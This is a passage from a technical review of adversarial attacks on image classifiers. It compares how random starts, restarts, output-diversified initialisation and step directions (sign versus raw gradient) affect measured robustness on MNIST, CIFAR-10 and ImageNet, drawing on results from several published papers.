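Tramèr and colleagues also tested R+FGSM with the true label on small networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For five ordinary networks, the random step made little difference overall, changing the error rate by between −1.6 and +5.0 points. For four of the five adversarially trained networks, it raised the error rate by 12.6 to 36.3 points. The fifth network randomly deletes part of its input during training, and its error rate fell slightly, from 11.6% to 11.1%. When the team trained the same design without these deletions,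 the random step raised the error rate from 4.3% to 40.6%.

### Curvature near the clean image

Tramèr's team attribute their results to sharp curvature of the loss very close to the clean image. They plotted the loss of the adversarially trained Inception v3 on a plane through an image. Near the image, the gradient pointed in a direction that did not lead to high loss farther away. In the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe R+FGSM as a trade-off in which the gradient step is shorter but the attack has a better chance of finding a direction that escapes gradient masking.

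A loss with one input value shows how this can work. The budget is 1, and the loss has slope +1 everywhere except within 0.1 of the clean input, where its slope is −1. The best attack moves right by the full budget and raises the loss by 0.8.

- FGSM uses the misleading slope at the clean input, moves left to −1 and lowers the loss by 0.8.
- Two gradient steps of 0.5 go left to −0.5 and then back to 0, so the loss does not change.
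- R+FGSM with α = 0.5 jumps to −0.5 or +0.5. The slope is +1 at both points, so the attack ends at 0 or +1, and the loss rises by 0.4 on average.

This is the same ranking as for the adversarially trained Inception v3.

With many pixel values, some gradient signs can be right and others wrong. Let a₀ measure how well the signs at the clean image match the overall trend of the loss, from −1 if all are wrong to +1 if all are right, with 0 for random guessing. Values that affect the loss more count for more. Let a₁ be the same measure for the gradient at a point half the budget away. As a fraction of the best possible gain, and ignoring the small region of misleading slope, FGSM achieves a₀, R+FGSM achieves a₁/2 and two gradient steps achieve (a₀ + a₁)/2. R+FGSM beats FGSM when a₁ is more than twice a₀, and it beats two gradient steps only when a₀ is negative. Under this simple model, the clean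 gradient was worse than random guessing for the adversarially trained Inception v3 and better for the other four ImageNet classifiers.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the average cosine similarity between single-step and iterative perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.13 for the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. If both perturbations used the full budget for every pixel value, they would have moved 56.5% of the values in the same direction for the ordinary network and 51% for the adversarially trained one. On 1,000 test images, the loss from the single-step attack was 19% of the loss from an iterative attack for the ordinary network and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients had a larger average norm, 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the single-step attack was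 weak on that network because of the gradient's direction rather than its size.

The random step in R+FGSM must have helped by changing the direction of the gradient step, not just by leaving less of the budget for it. R+FGSM's gradient step is only half the budget, which could help because a full step can overshoot. Tramèr's comparison does not include a half-length step from the clean image, but Kurakin's measurements at different budgets give a good idea of what it would do. On the ordinary Inception v3, halving the budget from 16 to 8 gained 2.3 points, far fewer than the 10.4 that the random step added. On the adversarially trained network, no step length that Kurakin's team tried along the clean gradient did much damage. Accuracy under the single-step attack stayed between 73.5% and 74.5% at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

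Step length matters more in some other networks. In the collapsed network that Teymourian and colleagues examined, a short step did more damage than a long one. A uniform random start would help there even if the gradient stayed the same, because it would leave some pixels closer to their clean values. Kurakin's team had picked a random budget for each training image, after finding that networks trained with a fixed budget became robust only to that budget. This may be why changing the step length did not expose their network's weakness.

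### CIFAR-10 classifiers

Wang and Zhang found the opposite effect on CIFAR-10. They trained three networks on single-step attacks with uniform random starts, using a different attack label for each network. They then attacked each network with all three labels, from the clean image and from a random start, with the budget and gradient step both set to 8 levels. The table gives accuracy from a clean start and then from a random start, so an increase means the random start weakened the attack.

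| Label used in training | Attack with the true label | Attack with the most confusing class | Attack with the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 55.8% → 63.6% | 55.4% → 63.6% | 75.5% → 79.8% |
| Least likely class | 46.6% → 56.6% | 44.0% → 55.6% | 70.7% → 76.4% |
| Most confusing class | 62.6% → 70.2% | 63.9% → 71.3% | 80.1% → 83.8% |

The random start weakened the attack in all nine comparisons, by 3.7 to 11.6 points. The effect is close in size to what the linear calculation predicts. The network trained with the true label has 89.8% accuracy on clean images. FGSM reduces this by 34.0 points when it starts from the clean image and by 26.2 points, or 77% as much, when it starts from a random point. This ratio was between 70% and 78% in eight of the nine comparisons and 62% in the ninth, where the attack from the clean image was weakest. The linear calculation applies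 to the loss, not to accuracy, so we shouldn't expect an exact match, but the results suggest that lost budget accounts for most of the effect.

Wang and Zhang also trained three networks without random starts, and two of these showed the reverse. Both had learned to resist single-step attacks by making the gradient at the clean input misleading, but a 7-step attack reduced their accuracy to zero. The table shows their accuracy under single-step attacks that use the true label.

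| Label used in training, without random starts | Clean images | Attack from the clean image | Attack from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 55.2% | 99.1% | 68.6% |
| Least likely class | 92.6% | 97.9% | 86.2% |
| Most confusing class | 86.4% | 70.7% | 73.0% |

The random start lowered accuracy by 30.5 points on the network trained with the true label and by 11.7 points on the one trained with the least likely class. On the network trained with the most confusing class, which kept 37.6% accuracy under the 7-step attack, the random start again made the single-step attack slightly weaker. The dataset, noise, step size and attack label were the same throughout, so this comparison is the best evidence that the effect of a random start depends on whether the clean gradient is misleading.

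Even where the random start strengthened the single-step attack, the attack remained far weaker than one with seven steps. The network trained with the true label was more accurate under this single-step attack than on clean images, but the seven-step attack made it misclassify every image. The gradient at a random point differs from the gradient at the clean image, but it may also be misleading.

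Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the average cosine similarity between the gradients at the clean image and at a random start while training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM with a budget of 8/255. The similarity started high and was still 0.95 just before the network collapsed. At that stage, a random start would have given the attack nearly the same gradient and wasted budget. Within one epoch, a single pass through the training data, the similarity fell to 0.05, and from then on a random start gave the attack an almost unrelated gradient. In that same epoch, accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

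### Differences between the experiments

The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiments differ in their noise and step size as well as in the quality of the clean gradient. On ImageNet, Tramèr's team used R+FGSM, which randomly moves every pixel value by exactly half the budget and then takes a half-length gradient step. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Zhang used uniform noise and a full-length step. R+FGSM wastes more of the budget than a uniform start when the loss is linear, so from the type of noise alone we would expect worse results on ImageNet, not better ones. On a curved loss, though, the shorter gradient step could be an advantage. Neither team compared the two types of noise on the same network.

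The choice of label probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The ImageNet attacks targeted the least likely class, but a random start weakened attacks that targeted this class in Wang and Zhang's main comparison. On most of Tramèr's adversarially trained MNIST networks, a random start strengthened attacks that used the true label.

A more serious problem is that all three networks in Wang and Zhang's main comparison had trained on single-step attacks with uniform random starts, so some of their higher accuracy against those attacks may come from that training. The losses are close to the predicted quarter, which suggests that the training had a small effect on the comparison, but a test on networks without it would be more convincing.

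The results for ordinary ImageNet classifiers are also hard to explain, because the random step raised their error rates by 5.6 to 10.4 points even though nobody had trained them to resist attacks. Tramèr and colleagues infer that the loss is generally less smooth near the clean image, even in ordinary networks. The low cosine similarity of 0.13 fits this explanation, but it could also mean that the loss is strongly curved throughout the allowed region at such a large budget. The effect does not seem to be universal, since the random step made little difference for ordinary MNIST networks.

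## How much does an iterative attack depend on where it starts?

The effect of the starting point on an iterative attack depends mainly on the network. On adversarially trained networks, a different start or a few more restarts usually lower measured accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and often by less than one. On networks whose gradients mislead the attack, the same changes can lower it by tens of points.

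Mądry and colleagues ran single-step and iterative attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks, letting each attack change a pixel value by up to 8 levels. The table gives each network's accuracy.

| Network | FGSM | Small random perturbation, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary training | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
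| Narrow, trained with PGD | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, trained with PGD | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The random perturbation weakened the single-step attack by 4.2 points on both networks trained with PGD. Neither network had trained on single-step attacks, so this supports the idea that lost budget explains Wang and Zhang's similar result. On the ordinary networks, the random perturbation strengthened the single-step attack. PGD also starts from a random point, but it beat both single-step attacks on all four networks, so its seven steps are enough to make up for any strength lost to the random start.

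### Many maxima with similar losses

Mądry's team also tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. They took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points around each one, and continued every run until the loss stopped rising. For any given image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers, whether the network was trained ordinarily or adversarially. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

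The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as one would expect two random points in the allowed region to be. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are typically within about one degree of perpendicular, so by this measure the perturbations were no more alike than random noise. Along the straight line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

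Some of this variety may be irrelevant to the classifier. If a pixel value has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero, and PGD leaves it at its random starting value. Mądry's team found that in their adversarially trained MNIST network, pixels below a certain brightness have no effect beyond the first layer. Two attacks on that network could therefore make the same changes to the pixels that affect the loss and still be far apart. The sign function adds to this irrelevant variety on other networks, because it moves a value with a tiny gradient as far as one with a large gradient.

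Mądry and colleagues concluded that PGD is close to the best that any attack can do with gradients alone. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist, but argued that such points must be hard to find. This is convincing for the images they tested, because if 100,000 random starts all miss a higher maximum, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 starts in 100,000 lead to it. But they tested only five images, which is too few to rule out that others behave differently.

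### How restarts help when losses are similar

On MNIST, restarts did lower the accuracy of the same team's adversarially trained network. The attack used a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a step size of 0.01.

| Attack | Starts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
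| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with 40 steps and by 2.5 points with 100. Extra steps lowered accuracy more per gradient than extra starts did. Going from 40 steps to 100 lowered it by 1.4 points with 60 more gradients per image, while the 19 extra starts at 40 steps required 760 more gradients per image for the 2.8-point drop.

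This gain is compatible with the tightly clustered losses, because accuracy depends on whether the loss crosses a threshold. Suppose the classifier gets a certain image wrong once the loss exceeds 0.693, the threshold for two classes, and the final losses from different starts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A histogram of these losses would show one narrow peak, but about 3% of the runs would cross the threshold, and twenty runs would have a 47% chance of including at least one success. With the same spread, practically no run would succeed if the mean were 0.30, and practically every run would if it were 1.20.

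Restarts therefore change the outcome only for images whose final losses are close to the threshold. In the 40-step test, such images made up 2.8% of the test set. A random sample of five images would have a 13% chance of including at least one of them.

### How far an attack must travel from a random start

An attack that starts from the clean image and takes k steps of size α can reach every corner of an ℓ∞ region of radius ε only if kα is at least ε. From a random start, kα must be at least 2ε, because a pixel may start at −ε from its clean value when its best position is +ε. Sharma and Chen (2017) followed this rule in the 40-step attacks of *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, using a step size of ε/40 from the clean image and 2ε/40 from random starts.

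If kα is less than 2ε, a share 1 − kα/(2ε) of the values start too far from their best position to reach it. The attack loses a smaller fraction of its strength than this, because those values still move part of the way. On a linear loss, the attack keeps a fraction c − c²/4 of the largest possible gain, where c = kα/ε. This is the same formula as for a single step from a uniform start.

| Total movement kα | Example with random starts | Values that cannot reach their best position | Share of the largest gain on a linear loss |
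|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 40 steps of ε/40 | 50% | 75% |
| 1.33ε | Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, 40 steps | 33% | 89% |
| 1.75ε | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 7 steps | 12.5% | 98% |
| 2ε | Sharma and Chen, 40 steps | 0% | 100% |

The MNIST row overstates the problem. Most MNIST pixels are completely black or white, and the attack must keep pixel values valid, so black pixels can only get brighter and white ones darker. The allowed range for these pixels is therefore ε = 0.3 wide instead of 2ε, and a total movement of 0.4 is enough to cross it. The shortfall affects only the grey pixels at the edges of the digits, so the benefit of 100 steps over 40 probably comes mostly from computing more gradients rather than from the longer reach.

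Under an ℓ2 budget, two points in the region can also be up to 2ε apart, but a uniform random start is usually about √2 · ε, or 1.4ε, from the best perturbation. This is because, in thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, and a random point is almost at right angles to any fixed direction.

Even 2ε may not be enough on a curved loss, where steps in the wrong direction use up some of the distance.

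### What restarts can and cannot find

Suppose that PGD succeeds on a particular image from 45% of random starts. The probability that five independent starts all fail is 0.55⁵, or 5%, so five starts succeed 95% of the time. In general, n starts that each succeed with probability p find an adversarial example with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate of one start | 5 starts | 20 starts | 10,000 starts |
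|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | over 99.9% |

A few restarts are enough when a substantial share of starts succeed. In the earlier example of a loss with two ends, a quarter of starts led to the worse end at ε = 0.5, so with two starts the chance that both end there is about 6%. When successful starts are rare, twenty restarts usually all fail. An attacker needs about 3/p starts for a 95% chance of success, where p is the share of starts that succeed. If twenty starts all fail on an image, the true success rate for that image could still be as high as 14%.

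The formula applies to one image at a time and gives badly wrong answers when p is an average over a test set. In the MNIST results above, a single 40-step run fooled the network on 5.7% of the images that it had classified correctly. If every image had a success rate of 5.7%, twenty starts would have reduced accuracy to about 31%, but they reduced it only to 90.4%. The attack fails from nearly every start on most images and succeeds from almost any start on some, so the result of one run on an image is a good predictor of the other nineteen. Although the random starts are independent, the outcomes across a test set are not, because every run on an image has the same loss surface.

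Restarts are less useful in adversarial training. Mądry's team used only one random start each time the network saw an image, because the next pass through the training data would use a new one.

### Networks that hide their adversarial examples

Restarts matter much more when the loss has many poor local maxima. Defences called logit pairing show how large the effect can be. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits to pairs of images. Adversarial logit pairing matches a clean image with an attacked version of it, while clean logit pairing matches two clean images. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%.

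Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan's team had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps and random target classes, the network classified only 0.6% of images correctly and assigned 98.6% of them to the target class. In plots, the loss surface around test images was bumpier than an ordinary network's, sometimes with lower loss close to the image. The attack needed more steps to cross this surface but still succeeded. These results are not exactly comparable with the published accuracy of 27.9%, which Kannan's team said came from different, unreleased networks.

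Engstrom and colleagues report no restarts, so their result shows the effect of more steps. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, varied both steps and restarts. They trained their own MNIST networks and attacked 1,000 test images with a budget of 76.5 levels, or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The small steps in the table are 2.55 levels long, as in Mądry's MNIST attack, and the large steps are 50 levels long.

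| Training method | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, otherwise clean training | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training alone | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The last two columns differ only in the number of starts. The additional starts lowered accuracy by 34 points for the network trained with logit squeezing, more than the larger and more numerous steps had, and by 4.7 points for the network trained only with adversarial training. Running the attack 10,000 times with 200 steps each requires two million gradients for every image that withstands every run.

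Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses from 10,000 starts for individual images, using the network trained with clean logit pairing. They marked a loss of 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1 for the correct class. With ten classes, any higher loss guarantees an error, because a class with a probability below 0.1 cannot be the most likely one. For some images, only runs from a good starting point reached a high loss, whereas Mądry's team found that final losses clustered narrowly. This dependence on the starting point explains why a few restarts would have left much of the apparent robustness in place.

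Using a different attack did not remove the need for restarts. Mosbach's team also tried SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss from thousands of random samples instead of using backpropagation. From a single start, SPSA left the logit squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy and the clean logit pairing network with 44.8%. PGD with 10,000 starts left both networks with far lower accuracy.

On larger images, taking more and larger steps lowered accuracy more than adding starts did. With a budget of 16 levels on CIFAR-10, going from 10 steps to 400 larger ones reduced the accuracy of a logit squeezing network from 27.0% to 7.0%, and using 100 starts reduced it further to 1.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the same changes reduced the accuracy of an adversarial logit pairing network released by Kannan's team from 31.8% to 10.0% and then to 3.6%. These experiments used 100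 starts instead of 10,000, so they may understate how much restarts can lower accuracy.

### Starting points that change the network's output

Uniform random starts produce nearly the same network outputs, even though they look very different from one another as images. Suppose a logit is a linear function of the pixel values, with gradient g. If each pixel value changes by a uniform random amount between −ε and +ε, most of the effects cancel, and the logit typically changes by about ε‖g‖₂/√3. A perturbation that follows the signs of the gradient changes it by ε‖g‖₁. With 3,072 gradient entries of equal size, the random change is about 1% as large.

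Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, designed starting points that differ in the network's output instead. Their method, Output Diversified Initialization (ODI), works as follows:

1. Draw a random number between −1 and 1 for each class, and call the list of these numbers w.
2. Multiply each logit by the number for its class and add up the results. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the image.
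3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient sign, and project the result into the allowed region.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once with the same w, then run PGD from the point reached.
5. For each restart, draw a new w.

In the notation used earlier, with f(x) for the logits and η for the step size, the update is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ(wᵀf(xₖ))) ).

For example, suppose that a network has three classes, cat, dog and horse, and that w is (−0.7, 0.9, 0.1). The first two steps then lower the logit for cat, raise the logit for dog and put little weight on the logit for horse. This helps the attack if the image shows a cat, but if it shows a dog, the network becomes more confident in the right answer and PGD must then overcome that. Both starts are useful because different restarts are meant to explore different parts of the output space.

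Tashiro and colleagues measured diversity as the average distance between the logits at pairs of starting points. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it was 0.38 for uniform starts and 6.41 for ODI. Two ordinary PGD steps from uniform starts raised diversity only to 0.43, so ODI's extra diversity comes from its random output directions, not its additional gradients.

They then compared attacks with twenty restarts, giving each run that used ODI two fewer PGD steps to keep the total computation equal. The table gives accuracy on adversarially trained networks, averaged over three trials.

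| Dataset | Uniform starts | ODI starts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 1.61 |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% | 1.2 |

The gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are much larger than the variation between trials, which was about 0.02 points on CIFAR-10. Tashiro's team suggest that the MNIST network benefits less because it is less nonlinear, so diverse inputs more readily produce diverse outputs.

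The main benefit is that the attack needs fewer gradients. On the CIFAR-10 network, ODI with 20 restarts of 20 steps used 400 gradients per image and reached 44.45%, while a carefully tuned PGD attack with uniform starts used 180,000 and reached 44.51%. Another attack, which aims each restart at a different wrong class, also used 180,000 gradients and reached 44.03%. A longer version of ODI reached 44.00% with 3,000. These four results are within about half a point of one another, which suggests that more searching would find few additional adversarial examples on this network.

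### Learning which starts succeed

ODI chooses its output directions without considering the network under attack. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, asked whether some directions work better than others. They ran ODI with 50 restarts on 11 defended networks and recorded the direction w for every successful attack. They then averaged the entries of w separately for the true class and for the class the network wrongly chose. If all directions worked equally well, both averages would be close to zero.

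On some networks, successful starts tended to lower the logit of the true class and raise that of the wrong class, as one would expect. On others, they tended to raise both logits, or even to raise the true class and lower the wrong one. There, the attack does better by first moving away from its goal. Liu's team suggest that this is due to gradient masking, which makes sense if the gradient near the clean image leads to a poor local maximum that a start farther away avoids.

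Their method, Adaptive Auto Attack, uses this pattern. The first run on each image uses a random direction. The attack then sums the successful directions across the test set and records the sign of each class's total. In later runs, it draws the entry for the true class from between −0.1 and 0.5 if the successful sign is positive, or between −0.5 and 0.1 if it is negative. It sets the entry for one other randomly chosen class to 0.8 or −0.8, again with the successful sign, and draws the remaining entries at random as before.

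Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of starting point on four defended CIFAR-10 networks, with five runs of 100 attack steps each. The table gives accuracy and uses the paper's names for the defences. The five runs from the clean image are identical, so that column is equivalent to a single run.

| Defence | Clean image | Uniform random | ODI | ODI with learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
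| RLPE | 60.77% | 60.65% | 59.74% | 59.65% |
| Self-adaptive | 54.38% | 54.29% | 53.49% | 53.34% |
| OAAT | 51.74% | 51.5% | 51.13% | 51.09% |
| Feature Scatter | 55.00% | 52.98% | 38.56% | 37.92% |

On RLPE, Self-adaptive and OAAT, five random starts were barely better than one clean start, and ODI added less than a point. On Feature Scatter, random starts gained 2 points and ODI added 14 more. The Feature Scatter network looked about as robust as the others under PGD with uniform restarts, but it had many adversarial examples that different starting points could reveal.

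Learned directions added little to ODI in this test. To see whether direction mattered, Liu's team also reversed the learned signs. On seven of the eleven networks, the reversed directions gave accuracies within about half a point of the learned ones. On a defence called Regularization, accuracy was 24.8% with reversed directions, 10.0% with random ones and 7.8% with learned ones. On another, Interpolation, it was 55.5%, 42.5% and 40.0%, in the same order. Compared with random directions, reversed ones therefore weakened the attack far more than learned ones strengthened it, mostly on networks that also gave very different results under PGD and stronger attacks.

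Adaptive Auto Attack also changes how it uses its restarts. Before each new run, it ranks the remaining images by loss and drops those with the lowest loss. It drops none at first, then a larger share over successive runs, and gives the images that stay more steps each time. This concentrates the restarts on images already close to the threshold, where a new start is most useful. The drawback is that an image with a low loss may still have a rare successful start, as in the logit pairing experiments. In tests on nearly 50 networks, the complete method lowered accuracy slightly more than AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, while using about a tenth of the forward passes.

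### Tests on recent models

One weakness of a clean start is that the attack may get stuck in a loop. With a fixed step size and only the sign of the gradient, each point determines the next, so if PGD returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same loop forever, as BIM did in the three-pixel example. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found such loops on many robust models from RobustBench. Often the attack alternated between two points on the edge of the allowed region, apparently because the loss kept rising towards a point outside it. Because more steps only revisit the same points, it can help to restart the attack from a different one.

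Doldo and colleagues tested this on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. The attack started at the clean image and took up to 500 steps of size ε/4. When it detected a loop, one version stopped and the other continued from a new random point.

On four of the models, unsuccessful runs entered a loop after 35 to 44 steps on average, which left time for roughly a dozen starts. The new starts lowered accuracy by 0.25 to 0.34 points. On the other three models, loops took hundreds of steps to appear, so the attack rarely had a chance to jump to a new start, and accuracy changed by 0.1 points or less. On all the models studied, the median successful attack needed only two or three steps.

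Other changes to the attack can shift accuracy by much more than a third of a point. Accuracies under RobustBench's combination of attacks differed from those under 1,000-step PGD by up to 3 points on the CIFAR-10 models and up to 7 points on the CIFAR-100 models. Uniform restarts are unlikely to close gaps this large.

Researchers often use restarts to check whether a defence masks its gradients. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes adversarial training that reuses earlier adversarial examples, reports that more PGD steps or restarts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, and takes this as a sign that the model does not mask its gradients. A small drop is weaker evidence than it seems, although a large one would have been a warning. Uniform restarts lowered the accuracy of Feature Scatter by only 2 points, but starts chosen to vary the network's output lowered it by another 14. *MemLoss*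 also evaluates its model with AutoAttack, which is a better test for gradient masking.

Restarts also seem to have little effect on comparisons between similar models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 encoders (networks that turn an input into a list of features) using a measure based on 10-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget. The rankings from one start and from five starts correlated above 0.97.

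The same was true of neural networks that steer robots across a grid. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) attacked what each robot sees with ten PGD steps of size 2ε/10. Taking the worst of five random starts lowered the robots' success rate by 3 to 8 points compared with a single start, but the ranking of the three training methods did not change.

Such rankings are less reliable when a model masks its gradients. In Liu's tests with 100 steps per image, the Interpolation defence kept 66.7% accuracy against PGD with uniform restarts, ahead of Fixing Data, a much larger network, at 65.1%. With ODI starts, Interpolation fell to 49.4%, while Fixing Data fell only to 64.5%. AutoAttack reduced Interpolation further, to 36.5%, and left Fixing Data at 64.3%.

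## Which direction should each step follow?

If the loss is linear, the sign of the gradient is the best direction for a single step under an ℓ∞ budget. Over many steps, its advantage over the unmodified gradient shrinks, and the choice of loss matters more because the loss determines the gradient. A better direction lowers measured accuracy by up to about five points on most adversarially trained networks, but it can lower it by more than twenty on networks whose gradients mislead the attack.

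### The steepest direction for each norm

Suppose an attack takes one step d of length 1. On a linear loss with gradient g, the step raises the loss by gᵀd. The steepest direction is the d that raises the loss most, and it depends on the norm used to measure length.

- Under ℓ∞, the best choice is sign(g), as in FGSM, and the gain is ‖g‖₁.
- Under ℓ2, the gain is ‖g‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between d and g. It is largest when d points along the gradient, so the best choice is g/‖g‖₂ and the gain is ‖g‖₂.
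- Under ℓ1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best choice is to spend everything on the entry with the largest gradient.

*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025), a paper on networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations, gives one formula for every ℓp norm:

dᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

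For p = 2, q is also 2 and the formula gives the normalised gradient. As p grows, q approaches 1 and the exponent approaches 0, so the nonzero entries approach the same size and differ only in sign.

For the gradient g = (3, 1, 0.1) and a budget of 1, the table compares the sign of g with g itself, each scaled to use the whole budget.

| Direction | Step under ℓ∞ | Gain | Step under ℓ2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
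| Sign | (1, 1, 1) | 4.1 | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 2.37 |
| Gradient | (1, 0.33, 0.03) | 3.34 | (0.95, 0.32, 0.03) | 3.16 |

The sign step achieves a larger gain than the rescaled gradient under ℓ∞, but a smaller one under ℓ2. The gap under ℓ∞ usually widens with more input values, because a few large gradient entries determine the scale and leave most of the others far from the ℓ∞ limit. If the 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image followed a normal distribution, the rescaled gradient would achieve only about a third of the sign step's gain.

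Clipping narrows this gap. If the attack adds g to the clean input and clips the result, the step is (1, 1, 0.1) and the gain is 4.01. If it adds 10g, the step is (1, 1, 1), which is the sign step. From a clean start, a clipped raw gradient step therefore becomes the sign step when the step size is very large.

### Sign or raw gradient over many steps

On a linear loss, small raw gradient steps reach the same corner as sign steps, but more slowly. With steps of 0.1g in the example above, the first value reaches the edge after 4 steps, the second after 10 and the third after 100. With sign steps of 0.25, all three values reach the edge after 4 steps.

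On a curved loss, moving every value at the same speed can be a disadvantage, because a tiny gradient is more likely than a large one to change sign a moment later. In the three-pixel example, BIM with a step size of 6 alternates between two points for ever. Suppose that each step instead follows the gradient, scaled so that the fastest value moves 6 levels:

1. The gradient of s at the clean image is (0.02, −0.05, 0.03). The first step changes the values by +2.4, −6 and, after clipping, +3.
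2. The gradient there is (−0.04, −0.026, 0.03). The second step brings the total changes to −3.6, −8 and +3, where s is +0.21.

This attack succeeds in two steps. Both attacks initially move the first value the wrong way, but this one moves it by 2.4 levels instead of the other's 6, so the next step can correct the mistake.

*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether iterative attacks need the sign function by comparing PGD with two attacks that use the raw gradient. The first drops the sign function but still clips the perturbation after every step. The second, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a hidden perturbation that may grow beyond the budget and clips only the copy added to the input.

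The hidden perturbation in RGD keeps information that clipping discards. Suppose three successive raw steps would change a pixel's perturbation by +3ε, +3ε and −ε. If the attack clips after every step, the perturbation goes from 0 to ε, stays there, and then returns to 0, so one small step cancels two larger ones. In RGD, the hidden perturbation goes to 3ε, 6ε and then 5ε, so the perturbation applied to the pixel stays at ε.

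The table gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. Yang's team tuned the step size separately for each attack.

| Attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps | Values at the edge after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with sign | 65.51% | 52.80% | 44.89% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| PGD with raw gradient | 58.74% | 50.36% | 45.58% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
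| RGD | 55.65% | 47.58% | 43.97% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

The first column does not compare raw steps with FGSM, so it does not contradict the linear calculation, although the sign step is the weakest there. PGD started from a random point, while the other two attacks started from the clean image. PGD's step was also short. Only 31.7% of its values were at the edge after one step, whereas a step of ε from a uniform start would have put about half of them there.

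After seven steps, the sign function beats the plain raw gradient by 1.35 points, and RGD beats the sign function by another 0.31. Yang and colleagues repeated the seven-step test in 19 combinations of network and budget, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. RGD matched PGD in two and beat it in the other 17, by at most 1.2 points. The plain raw gradient was weaker than the sign in 15, by as much as 4.9 points at a budget of 16/255. In a separate test at that budget, the gap between RGD and PGD narrowed as the number of steps rose from 5 to 20. Switching between a clean and a random start changed each attack's result on the first network by less than 0.2 points.

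Yang's team attribute the success of the sign function to its larger changes, which push more values to the edge of the allowed region. In support, they show that for a network with one hidden layer, an upper bound on the gain from each step grows with the size of the change. But a higher upper bound does not guarantee a larger gain. RGD was also the strongest attack even though it left more values inside the region than PGD did, so the number of values at the edge is at best part of the explanation.

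Sign steps can also end in a loop, as described earlier, whereas raw gradient steps become shorter near a smooth maximum. In one loop that Doldo and colleagues recorded on a robust CIFAR-10 model, the gradient signs at the two points the attack alternated between had a cosine similarity of about 0.7, so about 15% of the signs flipped at every step.

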